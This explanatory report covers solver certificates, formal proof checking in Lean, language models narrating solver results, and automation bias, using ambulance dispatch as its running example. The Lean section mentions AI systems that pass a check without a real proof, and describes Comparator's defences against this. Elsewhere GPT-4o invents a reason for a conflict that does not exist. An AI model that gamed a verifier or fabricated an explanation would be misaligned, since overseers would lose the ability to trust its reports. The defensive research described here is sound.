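A solver is a large program that can have bugs, and the dispatcher cannot repeat its search. But checking a result can be much simpler than finding it if the solver supplies a certificate. This is a record that lets a simple, independent program confirm the result.

A person can confirm that route A takes 12 minutes by adding 4 minutes for Station Road, 5 for Park Street and 3 for Weir Lane. Confirming that no route is faster requires evidence about every alternative. If there are only three routes, a person can check them all. A city with 10,000 road sections has far too many routes to list, but a short certificate can still show that none is faster.

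### A certificate for "nothing is faster"

The solver attaches a number d to every junction, normally the shortest time in which the ambulance could get there. The checker confirms that d is 0 at the start. Then, for every open road that leads from a junction u to a junction v in t minutes, it tests whether

d(v) ≤ d(u) + t.

If every road passes, no route to the patient's address can take less time than the value of d there. Each road takes at least as long as the increase in d along it, so a whole route takes at least as long as the total increase.

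In the example, the two junctions along route A get the values 4 and 9, and the patient's address gets 12. Route B has one junction, 7 minutes from the start and 8 from the patient. The last road of route A passes the check because 12 ≤ 9 + 3, and the last road of route B passes because 12 ≤ 7 + 8. The checker makes one comparison per road and direction, at most 20,000 for the city, without listing any routes.

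It doesn't matter how the solver found these numbers. Wrong numbers either fail a comparison or prove a weaker but still true bound, such as "no route takes less than 11 minutes". However, the checker skips the underpass on route C because the network labelled it flooded. If the underpass were open, the test would be 12 ≤ 0 + 9, and the certificate would fail.

### Certificates for other results

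| Claim | Certificate | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| This plan reaches the goal | the plan | carries out the actions in the model, testing that each is allowed and that the goal holds at the end |
| These values meet all requirements | the values | substitutes them into every requirement |
| No solution costs less than this | numbers that prove a bound | tests the bound, as with the junctions |
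| No solution exists | a log of the solver's reasoning | tests each line of the log |
| This design can break a rule | a sequence of events that breaks it | replays the events |
| This theorem is true | a formal proof | tests every inference |

Researchers check plans with separate validators such as VAL. The validator should read the rules with its own code, because a program that shares the planner's code also shares its bugs. A validator confirms that a plan works, but not that it is the shortest.

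The design row refers to model checkers, programs that explore the states a design can reach. Suppose dispatch software must never send one ambulance to two calls. A model checker might return a counterexample in which ambulance 7 accepts a call, its radio drops out, the software marks it as free, and a second dispatcher assigns it to another call. Any developer can replay those four events. If the model checker finds no violation, there are no events to replay, so the claim that the software is safe needs a proof.

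Proofs of impossibility come in several formats. VeriPB checks proofs written as inequalities, which suit rules that involve counting. In the roster from the discussion of conflict sets, let nᵢ be 1 if crew i works the night shift and 0 otherwise, for crews 1, 2 and 3, and let m₃ be 1 if crew 3 works the morning and 0 otherwise.

| Requirement | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Someone works the night | n₁ + n₂ + n₃ ≥ 1 |
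| Crew 1 cannot work nights | −n₁ ≥ 0 |
| Crew 2 cannot work nights | −n₂ ≥ 0 |
| Crew 3 must work the morning | m₃ ≥ 1 |
| Crew 3 works at most one of the two shifts | −m₃ − n₃ ≥ −1 |

Adding all five lines gives 0 ≥ 1, which is false, so no roster exists. The checker only has to do the addition.

### A proof of impossibility, line by line

SAT solvers look for a way to set yes-or-no statements so that a list of requirements holds. Their usual proof format is DRAT. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, illustrate it with four statements, a to d, and eight requirements that cannot all hold:

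1. a or b or not c
2. not a or not b or c
3. b or c or not d
4. not b or not c or d
5. not a or not c or not d
6. a or c or d
7. not a or b or d
8. a or not b or not d

The proof has four lines, and the checker uses one kind of inference. When all but one of the options in a requirement are false, the remaining option must be true.

| Line of the proof | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| Add "not a" | tests that the addition is safe, as explained below |
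| Delete requirement 7 | accepts it, since dropping a requirement cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable |
| Add "b" | assumes b is false; then 1 forces c to be false, 6 forces d to be true, and 3 forces d to be false, a contradiction |
| Declare a contradiction | with a false and b true, 8 forces d to be false, 6 forces c to be true, and 4 forces d to be true, which confirms it |

The first line needs a longer test. Suppose there were a solution in which a is true. Switching a to false could break only requirements 1, 6 and 8, because only they list "a" as an option. The checker therefore tests whether another option in each of them must already be true.

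- For requirement 1, it assumes that a is true, b false and c true. Requirement 7 then forces d to be true and 5 forces it to be false.
- For requirement 6, it assumes that a is true and c and d are false. Requirement 2 forces b to be false and 7 forces it to be true.
- For requirement 8, it assumes that a, b and d are true. Requirement 2 forces c to be true and 5 forces it to be false.

All three assumptions fail, so switching a to false would break nothing. If the problem has any solution, it has one in which a is false, so the proof can safely add "not a".

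With four statements, a person could instead try all 16 combinations of true and false. Nobody can do that with thousands of statements, but the checker can still go through the proof one line at a time without guessing.

### Checked and understood

Heule and colleagues used this format to settle the open question of whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They found that this is possible for n up to 7,824 but not for n = 7,825.

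A computer can check a valid division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To prove the impossibility, the researchers split the problem into a million cases and ran 800 processor cores for about two days. The search took about 35,000 processor hours, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. The main advantage of this kind of proof is that the checker is much simpler than the solver, although checking can still be slow.

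The checker must also start from the original problem. The solver in this case worked on a simplified version with 14,672 requirements instead of 18,944, so the proof had to justify that simplification too. Otherwise a bug in the simplifying step could have gone unnoticed.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, made with a formally verified program. The check took 2,608 processor days and confirmed the result "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". A proof log cannot show that the encoding is correct, so Heule and colleagues kept the program that writes the formula to 19 lines, short enough for a person to read.

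Nobody understands the theorem better after reading 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information". They did find one part that people can follow. In every valid division up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 fall in one group, and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Since

5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825²,

the number 7,825 fits in neither group. But only the computation establishes that those four numbers always fall that way.

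Čyras and colleagues describe a similar weakness in early expert systems, which showed the chain of rules behind each decision but not the goals or strategy that the chain served. A display should therefore offer a certificate as a reason to accept a claim and give the explanation separately.

### Proofs checked by Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, tests every inference. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use it to judge whether AI systems have solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system under pressure to succeed may find ways to pass a check without a proof, so they run each submission through a tool called Comparator, which accepts it only under three conditions:

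- It proves exactly the statement in the evaluators' own copy, with every definition unchanged.
- It assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.
- The kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator replays it from scratch, ignoring the submitter's own run.

Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which it runs, and the kernel is not completely reliable. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of problems stated in Lean, reports that developers have had to fix at least one exploitable bug in the kernel.

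The condition about the statement also applies to the dispatcher's system. Its checker should take the map and the road labels from the service's records. If the checker took them from a file that the solver had written, a solver that dropped a road by mistake would pass the check.

A proof can pass a formal check before researchers understand it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, turned it into Lean. The researchers noticed a gap in the draft only afterwards. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to find that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

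### A valid proof of the wrong statement

In November 2025, Nguyễn asked a forum of Lean users whether it was a big deal that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 by itself (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, explained that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, and its proof appeared to settle nothing about the harder one in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem in the later collections that contain the easier version. The formal statement also contained an unintended extra assumption, though *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proof did not use it. It was therefore misleading to say that Lean had verified the solution to problem 124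 without specifying that this was the easier version.

One missing condition can make a hard problem trivial. Erdős problem 728 originally asked for whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b larger than n + C log n. For any ε below 1, the choice a = b = n works once n is large enough, because n! × n! divides itself. Lean would accept that as a proof. The intended problem also requires a + b to exceed n only slightly. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) uses a dozen lemmas to set out Aristotle's Lean proof in ordinary mathematics.

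Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. Almost half misrepresented the original, for instance by omitting a condition. Another 35% came from overlooking how Lean defines something, such as subtraction on natural numbers, where 3 minus 5 is 0. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 unfaithful, but only three weakened the claim and so risked a false success. Four were impossible to prove as written, and the other seven were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.

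People with relevant expertise had reviewed those statements. The error rate can be much higher when the prover writes both the statement and the proof. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports that Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of 823 textbook problems, but that only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the meaning of the textbook problems. This is an informal post that was not peer reviewed, so the exact figure deserves caution, but the result still supports having someone other than the prover write or review the statement.

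The same gap can arise in the ambulance service's problem model, where "reach the patient soonest" might become "reach the street address soonest". If the entrance to a block of flats is on another street, a valid certificate proves the fastest route to the wrong place. The methods used for *Formal Conjectures* can be applied here with little change. Its contributors write small test cases with known answers and let provers try to disprove statements, which often exposes a mistake. The service could run its model on past calls for which crews know the best route, and ask the solver to prove things that should be false, such as "no address in the city is reachable on a dry day". If the solver succeeds, the rules contradict each other or leave out a road. These tests can expose errors in the model, but not a wrong road label.

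### Proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed using certificates for the behaviour of AI systems more generally. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the dispatcher, such a proof might show that the system never routes an ambulance through deep water, given a model of the roads, the river and the aerial camera.

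The objection is that the proof is about symbols in the model, not the physical road. Like any result of a search, it holds only if the model is right, and nobody can prove that a model of the physical world is right. Marra and colleagues add that researchers have yet to establish when guarantees for the separate parts of a hybrid system extend to the whole.

Defenders can reply that a world model need not be exact, because it can include its own uncertainty. When full certification isn't feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest proving bounds on probabilities or giving guarantees for stated operating conditions. For example, Route A has at most a 15% chance of being blocked, no matter how the floods are related, so a proof could guarantee at least an 85% chance that it is open. The system could also withdraw the guarantee when the images are too old.

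This reply answers part of the objection. The 85% is right only if the network's probabilities for the three roads are right, and only tests of the network, not a proof, can show that. The proof is still useful because it reduces the question "is this route safe?" to a short list of assumptions that people can test, but it does not justify calling the result "guaranteed safe".

### Wording the label "verified"

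A "verified" label should name the claim, the checker and the assumptions. *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 768* (2026) does this well. It names the theorem and the versions of Lean and its library, lists the three axioms, and states that the formal theorem has no extra conditions. It also says that Aristotle produced the formal proof and that the paper's author directed and audited it, so readers can see that the auditor was not independent. Another good example is a note in Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, on a disproof of an Erdős conjecture. The note lists the disproof's axioms and says that the theorem is weaker than a related one. A similar statement about problem 124 would have prevented much of the confusion.

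An operator needs the same information in fewer words:

| What the checker has confirmed | Label on the first screen |
|---|---|
| The roads on route A connect and their times add up | "Route takes 12 minutes on this map. A faster one may exist." |
| The bound of 12 minutes as well | "Separate program confirms: no faster route on this map if the road conditions below are right. It did not check the road conditions." |
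| A proof that there is no route | "Separate program confirms: no open route on this map if the road conditions below are right." |
| Every step of a network engineer's plan | "All steps are allowed, and the final settings meet the 25 ms limit in the model. The delays are forecasts." |
| Nothing yet | "Solver reports the fastest route. Independent check still running." |

The second level can hold the name and version of the checker, the version of the map, the exact labels it used, and who last reviewed the rules. A tick belongs beside the status line, not beside "Weir Lane open", where it would suggest that someone had checked the road.

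If a check fails, the screen should show "not confirmed" rather than "wrong", because the error may be in how the solver wrote its log. Route A may still be usable, and the checker can confirm its 12 minutes separately.

The label may also have to change when the dispatcher corrects a fact. Marking a road as flooded removes a comparison from the junction test, so the 12-minute bound still holds. The program then only needs to confirm that route A doesn't use that road. Marking a road as open adds a comparison that may fail, as it does for the underpass, so the screen should remove the label immediately and restore it only after a new certificate passes.

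## Shortening explanations and putting them into plain language

A dispatcher needs an explanation that takes seconds to read, whereas a checking program can work through a proof of any length. The most direct explanation of a computed result is a trace, which lists the rules that apply and the facts that trigger each one. A trace is faithful, since every line corresponds to a rule in the problem model and to facts that the search used, but it is hard to use because it gives every line the same weight. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid mention a planner that can move only coloured blocks. If every block is coloured, the trace still includes the colour, even though it never affects which blocks the planner can move. Similarly, a trace for route A might confirm that the ambulance is narrow enough for every road.

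### Removing and grouping details

Saribatur and her co-authors define two ways to shorten a trace, and illustrate both with three rules about flowers:

- A flower needs water if it grows in water.
- A flower needs water if it grows in mud.
- A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves.

The rules have to classify three flowers.

| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Scent |
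|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spiky | water | larger than the leaves | yes |
| 2 | spiky | mud | smaller than the leaves | no |
| 3 | spiky | sand | larger than the leaves | no |

All three flowers have spiky leaves, so the leaves cannot explain why one has a scent and another does not, and removal deletes that detail. Water and mud have the same effect, so grouping merges them into "water or mud". The full trace for flower 1 is "scent, because it has spiky leaves, needs water since it grows in water, and has a large head". The shortened trace is "scent, because it needs water since it grows in water or mud, and has a large head".

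A program can test whether a shortening is safe. Let P be the rules, F the facts of one case, S(P, F) everything that the solver concludes from them, and m the operation that deletes and merges details. The shortening is safe for a set of cases if, for every F in the set,

m(S(P, F)) = S(m(P), m(F)).

Shortening the full answer must give the same result as running the shortened rules on the shortened facts. Deleting the size of the head fails this test because flower 2 would then wrongly have a scent. Adding sand to the group "water or mud" also fails, because flower 3 would wrongly have a scent.

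The guarantee covers only the cases tested. For example, a fourth flower that has smooth leaves and a large head and grows in water has no scent under the full rules but has one under the shortened rules. A sufficient reason for flower 1's scent would still include the spiky leaves, because it must hold whatever the other facts are. The ambulance service could group "flooded" and "blocked by a fallen tree" as "closed", but only while every vehicle has to avoid both. The program therefore has to repeat the test whenever the rules, the fleet or the range of cases changes.

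Grouping also affects how people check perceived facts. If the network confuses water with mud and the error makes no difference, an explanation that says "water or mud" is still true. But someone comparing the label with the image needs to know which one the network reported, so the display should keep the original label one tap away.

### Whether shorter explanations help

Saribatur and colleagues tested both operations on people recruited online. Participants learned three rules, one each for flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new examples without explanations. The paper reports 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97: 19 people saw full traces, 19 saw grouped traces, 15 saw traces with details removed, and 44 saw traces with both changes.

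Accuracy differed between the groups (p = 0.049). People who saw grouped explanations, with or without removal, classified more examples correctly than those who saw full traces. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw explanations with both grouping and removal answered faster than those who saw full traces (p = 0.018) and those who saw grouping alone (p = 0.017). Confidence and ratings of how useful the explanations were did not change significantly.

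The accuracy result is fragile. Its overall p-value of 0.049 is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a few different answers could have moved it to the other side. The comparisons with the full trace have lower p-values, 0.009 for grouping and 0.016 for both changes, but these appear not to be corrected for multiple comparisons. Four groups make six pairs, and a common correction multiplies each p-value by six, which gives 0.054 and 0.096. The evidence on speed is stronger (p = 0.001 overall), but it supports adding removal to grouping rather than using removal by itself.

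The tasks were also simple, with six attributes per example, and the researchers suggest that the full traces may have been too easy for further pruning to improve accuracy. Pruning could help more with a 200-line trace. However, participants were learning a rule from correct explanations, while the dispatcher has to notice when a fact in the explanation is wrong. Nobody will check a detail that the program has removed. It seems reasonable to show the shortened explanation first and keep the full trace on the second level.

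### Turning a search tree into sentences

A search that simulates possible futures produces a tree instead of a chain of rules. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, explain such a search for a public-transport service that assigns each passenger's request to a vehicle. Its planner uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible sequences of later requests and spends most of its effort on the assignments that look promising. The explanation involves no language model:

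1. The dispatcher fills in a question template, such as "Will [passenger 1] be [dropped off] [late]?"
2. A program turns the question into a logical formula, AG (t_est ≤ t_d + t_a). Here t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d the time the passenger asked for, and t_a the delay allowed. A means "on every branch of the tree" and G means "at every point along it".
3. The program checks the formula at every situation in the tree and records each violation and its size.
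4. It calculates how often violations occur, their average size and their range.
5. It inserts these figures into an answer template.

The fourth step is needed because a single late arrival anywhere in the tree makes the formula false, and a reader given only "no" could not tell how rare the late arrival was.

When the dispatcher asks "why not the other vehicle?", the program first checks whether that vehicle would break a fixed rule, such as its seat limit, and then whether it would be late. If the search has hardly explored that option, the dispatcher can ask for more information, and the program extends the search from that branch before it answers.

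Even exact figures can mislead when a template words them badly. In one sample answer, the expected delay "averages around 23 minutes", with a range of 19 to 27, and the vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases. The method averages only over violations, so the average over all cases is about 0.1 × 23 = 2.3 minutes. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the passenger will probably be 23 minutes late. The 10% may not be the chance of being late either, because the program counts violations over the situations in the tree, and MCTS explores promising branches more than others. A safer wording would be "On time in most situations searched; where late, by 19 to 27 minutes".

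In a survey of 82 people, An and colleagues compared these written answers with a map and with a drawing of the search tree. On average, participants rated the written answers as more understandable, satisfying and complete, and as more helpful for judging the planner's reliability. Participants did not have to decide whether an assignment was good, so the survey does not show that written answers improve decisions.

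### Language models as narrators

Templates take expert effort to write and cover only the questions their writers expected. A language model can accept a question in any wording and phrase the answer to fit. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the work into formalising the question, deciding it and narrating the result. A certificate covers only the deciding step, so errors can enter when the question is formalised or the result is narrated.

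If the language model misreads the question, the solver can give a correct answer to something the person did not ask. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026), a language model interpreted 21 questions about a simulated agent crossing slippery ice. It identified the situation being asked about in 20 of them, but the action in only 15.

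The risk is greater when the language model writes the whole problem model. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) reports a manual review of 359 optimisation models that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote and that gave the right number. Four of them (1.1%) misrepresented the problem in a way that happened not to affect the answer, but such an error can change the answer as soon as the travel times or limits change. The review left out models that gave wrong numbers, so 1.1% is not the overall error rate.

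Omission is the easiest narration error to count. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o explained why a user's alternative to a university degree plan or a project schedule would not work. GPT-4o received the solver's conflict set either as a plain list or with links between requirements that involve the same decisions. The last row for each task gives the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of education a reader needs.

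| Average per explanation | Plain list | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Degree plans: reasons mentioned | 64% | 84% |
| Degree plans: words | 62 | 82 |
| Degree plans: years of education | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| Project schedules: reasons mentioned | 69% | 85% |
| Project schedules: words | 85 | 107 |
| Project schedules: years of education | 16.5 | 15.6 |

The links helped considerably, but the explanations still left out about one reason in six. With fewer than five reasons, GPT-4o could give complete explanations even from a plain list, so the four facts behind route A should cause little trouble. The index also shows that fluent text is not necessarily plain language. Long course names inflate it, but an explanation that requires almost 21 years of education is too hard for most students.

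Language models also invent reasons. One question in the same paper is why a course called Programming Fundamentals is not in the third semester. The solver finds no conflict in placing it there, and that semester would have been just as good. GPT-4o, given only the plan and the data, accepted the question's assumption that there must be an obstacle and replied that the change would violate the prerequisite timing of courses scheduled earlier.

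A subtler error appears in an answer that the paper presents as free of mistakes. The university requires students to take Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming before a compulsory course on operating systems. Every course name in GPT-4o's answer is correct, and the only error is the statement that students need to complete both. The recommended plan leaves out Object Oriented Programming, so a student who believed the explanation would think the plan broke a rule.

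Lu and colleagues had a language model explain the search tree without any logical formulas. Of its 21 explanations, 15 contained all the key items the researchers looked for. The paper's sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. At 34.1%, moving down would look much safer than the chosen move, which has a risk of 58.4%. Checking whether the answer mentions risk cannot reveal this contradiction, and the paper's discussion of the sample does not mention it.

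Computing the evidence first reduces such errors. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) added language models to the public-transport explainer and tested it on 620 questions. On the first attempt, GPT-4o scored 42% for factual consistency when it answered alone, and 72% when it put into words the evidence that logical queries had extracted from the search tree. For Llama 3.1, the score rose from 26% to 68%. An automatic checker produced these scores, so 72% does not mean that exactly 28% of the answers were false.

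Much simpler narration is more reliable. Huang and Deng gave five small open models a verified yes-or-no verdict to report, without trying to mislead them. Of the 240 answers, 4 stated the opposite conclusion, all from one model. Models can make this mistake because "no solution" is sometimes good news. For example, if a solver checks whether dispatch software could send one ambulance to two calls and finds no way for that to happen, the software is safe.

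Most of these figures come from older or smaller models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. They don't show how many mistakes remain.

### Whether people notice

None of these studies inserted false sentences into a narration and counted how many readers noticed them. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since researchers who knew the rules, were shown the conflict and were looking for errors still missed the mistaken "and".

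Automatic graders are a poor substitute for a careful reader. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues used language models to explain rules for finding faults in electrical circuits, and other language models to grade the explanations. The grading models scored these explanations higher than handwritten templates from earlier studies. But when the researchers read the explanations for one task, they found that several with high grades did not account for the structure of the circuit, which was a critical error. In the trial that followed, people who received the selected explanations did no better than people who learned from examples alone. Short explanations written by experts did help participants who started at a higher level, although the researchers call these results exploratory.

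Readers' impressions of an explanation are also unreliable. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports that programmers found error messages reworded by a language model more readable and less demanding than the originals, but notes that explanations that feel clearer may still not help people repair the program. Fluent wording can also increase trust without improving accuracy.

### A safer arrangement

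A language model is safest to use when the solver does the computation and the wording is checked afterwards. For example, the dispatcher might type "can't they just use the underpass?"

1. The language model translates this into one of a fixed set of formal queries, here "compare route A with route C".
2. The screen shows "Comparing route A with route C", so that the dispatcher can correct a misreading.
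3. The solver answers and writes a record: route C, 9 minutes, ruled out because the underpass is flooded, image from 14:10.
4. The language model puts the record into a sentence.
5. A program compares every name and number in the sentence with the record. If anything fails to match, the screen shows a template answer instead.

*OptiChat* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. Its language model answers questions about a solved optimisation problem by calling the solver and predefined functions, but it can also generate code, which is harder to check than a fixed query. Translating new goals is riskier than translating questions, because a mistranslated goal changes what the search optimises. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test goal translation in their user study, because they switched it off so that every participant would solve the same problem.

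Matching names and numbers catches invented figures but misses other faults:

| Sentence | Solver's record | Does matching catch it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Route C takes 8 minutes." | 9 minutes | yes | show the template |
| "Route A takes 9 minutes and route C takes 12." | the reverse | no | let the program insert each route's time |
| "Mill Road and the underpass must reopen." | either is enough | no | use fixed wording for "and", "or" and "not" |
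| "Park Street blocks route A." | Park Street and Weir Lane both block it | no | require every fact in the record to appear |
| "Route A is the fastest." | best found so far | no | let the program write the status |

The last remedy should apply to every conclusion. Huang and Deng recommend that a program derive the conclusion directly from the verified verdict, because misleading text beside the verdict can make a language model state the opposite.

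These remedies leave little for the language model to write. A dispatcher has seconds to read and asks a few kinds of question, so the model should interpret the question and leave the answer to templates. The family-planning study supports this, since participants who received template answers scored about as well as those who received conversational ones. A network engineer with nine conflicting requirements and 20 minutes may gain more from connected prose, provided the solver's own list stays next to it.

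## Why people overtrust computed results and what reduces it

A dispatcher with the aerial image of Weir Lane beside the recommendation can still send the ambulance into the water if they never look at the image. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as following a recommendation to take a flooded route. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as forgetting a weak bridge that is not on the map.

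*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Participants acted on false alerts and overlooked mistakes the software didn't flag. But correct alerts greatly reduced the number of mistakes, so switching the software off would have been a poor remedy. Clinicians also make such errors at work. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which they accepted a false automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

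Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. With a hybrid system, the most likely mistake is to trust the perceived facts and the problem model because the search is trustworthy.

### Why computed results invite it

Long derivations, precise numbers, and words such as "optimal" and "proved" seem likely to make people overtrust computed results. Only the effect of long derivations has much experimental support.

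People tend to accept an answer when working it out themselves would take a lot of effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), participants looked for the exits of mazes with an AI's suggestions. When they saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong ones more often in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 mazes. Repeating a search through thousands of routes is much harder than solving either maze, so the same effect probably applies to the results of such a search, but these participants never saw a formal derivation or proof.

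The claim that precise numbers make people trust a result more is an inference. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* argues that a figure such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise and authoritative even to teachers who know that detection software makes mistakes. But its experiment compares readings of 87% and 7%, which tests the effect of high and low values. To test precision, researchers would have to compare "12 minutes" with "12.37 minutes" for the same route. Rounding to the nearest minute is still sensible, because the travel times are not accurate to the second.

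The effect of words like "optimal" and "proved" is also inferred, and the closest evidence is mixed. Cau and colleagues compared explanations in three styles of reasoning for a neural network's classification of digits and reviews. Inductive explanations, which argue from particular cases, were the most persuasive, even when the AI was wrong. Deductive explanations, the style closest to a proof, had effects that varied with the task and the network's uncertainty. The study did not test proofs from a solver, which might affect people differently.

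A system's good record encourages overtrust, however its results are displayed. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. The bias is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. The dispatcher's equivalent of "normal" is "open", which is also the more dangerous label to get wrong.

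Even careful checking can build false confidence. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and a new dispatcher checks 30 of them. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of new dispatchers would find no errors and could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time.

### How often wrong advice misleads people

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

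| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The exact figures may not hold in practice, where the error rate and the stakes differ.

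Many researchers hoped that explanations would protect people by exposing bad reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly accepting its answers would gain little. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions.

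People working alone judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly, and the AI judged 84% correctly. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. The logic questions showed the same pattern.

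Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on it less.

Later studies mostly agree that explanations offer little protection:

- In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters used several forms of AI help. When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict with evidence and reasoning lowered the odds of a correct label by about 54% compared with no help. A verdict with a confidence level lowered them by 30%.
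- *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations in the form of images did not significantly protect them.
- *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analyses written by a language model to predictions of people's income and of reoffending. Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not change significantly.

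The first of these studies found no significant harm from showing a verdict alone, but it may still do harm, because some of the nonsignificant effects were nearly as large as the 30%. Showing a confidence level accompanied a loss in that study, but in *Engaging with AI* (2025) it significantly improved how people adjusted their reliance, while text and visual explanations did not.

### What the combined evidence shows

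*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the analysis that Scaraggi and colleagues cite, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64. Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference.

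How well the combination performed depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better alone. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. When classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

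This supports asking dispatchers to judge the labels and leaving the comparison of routes to the search. But there is little direct evidence for dividing the work this way. Only three of the pooled experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the same data. The typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice, and participants never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave this feedback.

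| Explanations shown | Number of results | Combination compared with the better of the two alone | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Feedback may let people learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. But no experiment in the set varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Bansal and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. Their participants received feedback after every answer and did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence level did not improve their performance further.

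### When people check

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice. Checking takes time and effort, and people do it when they expect enough in return. A simple version of this account is that a person checks if

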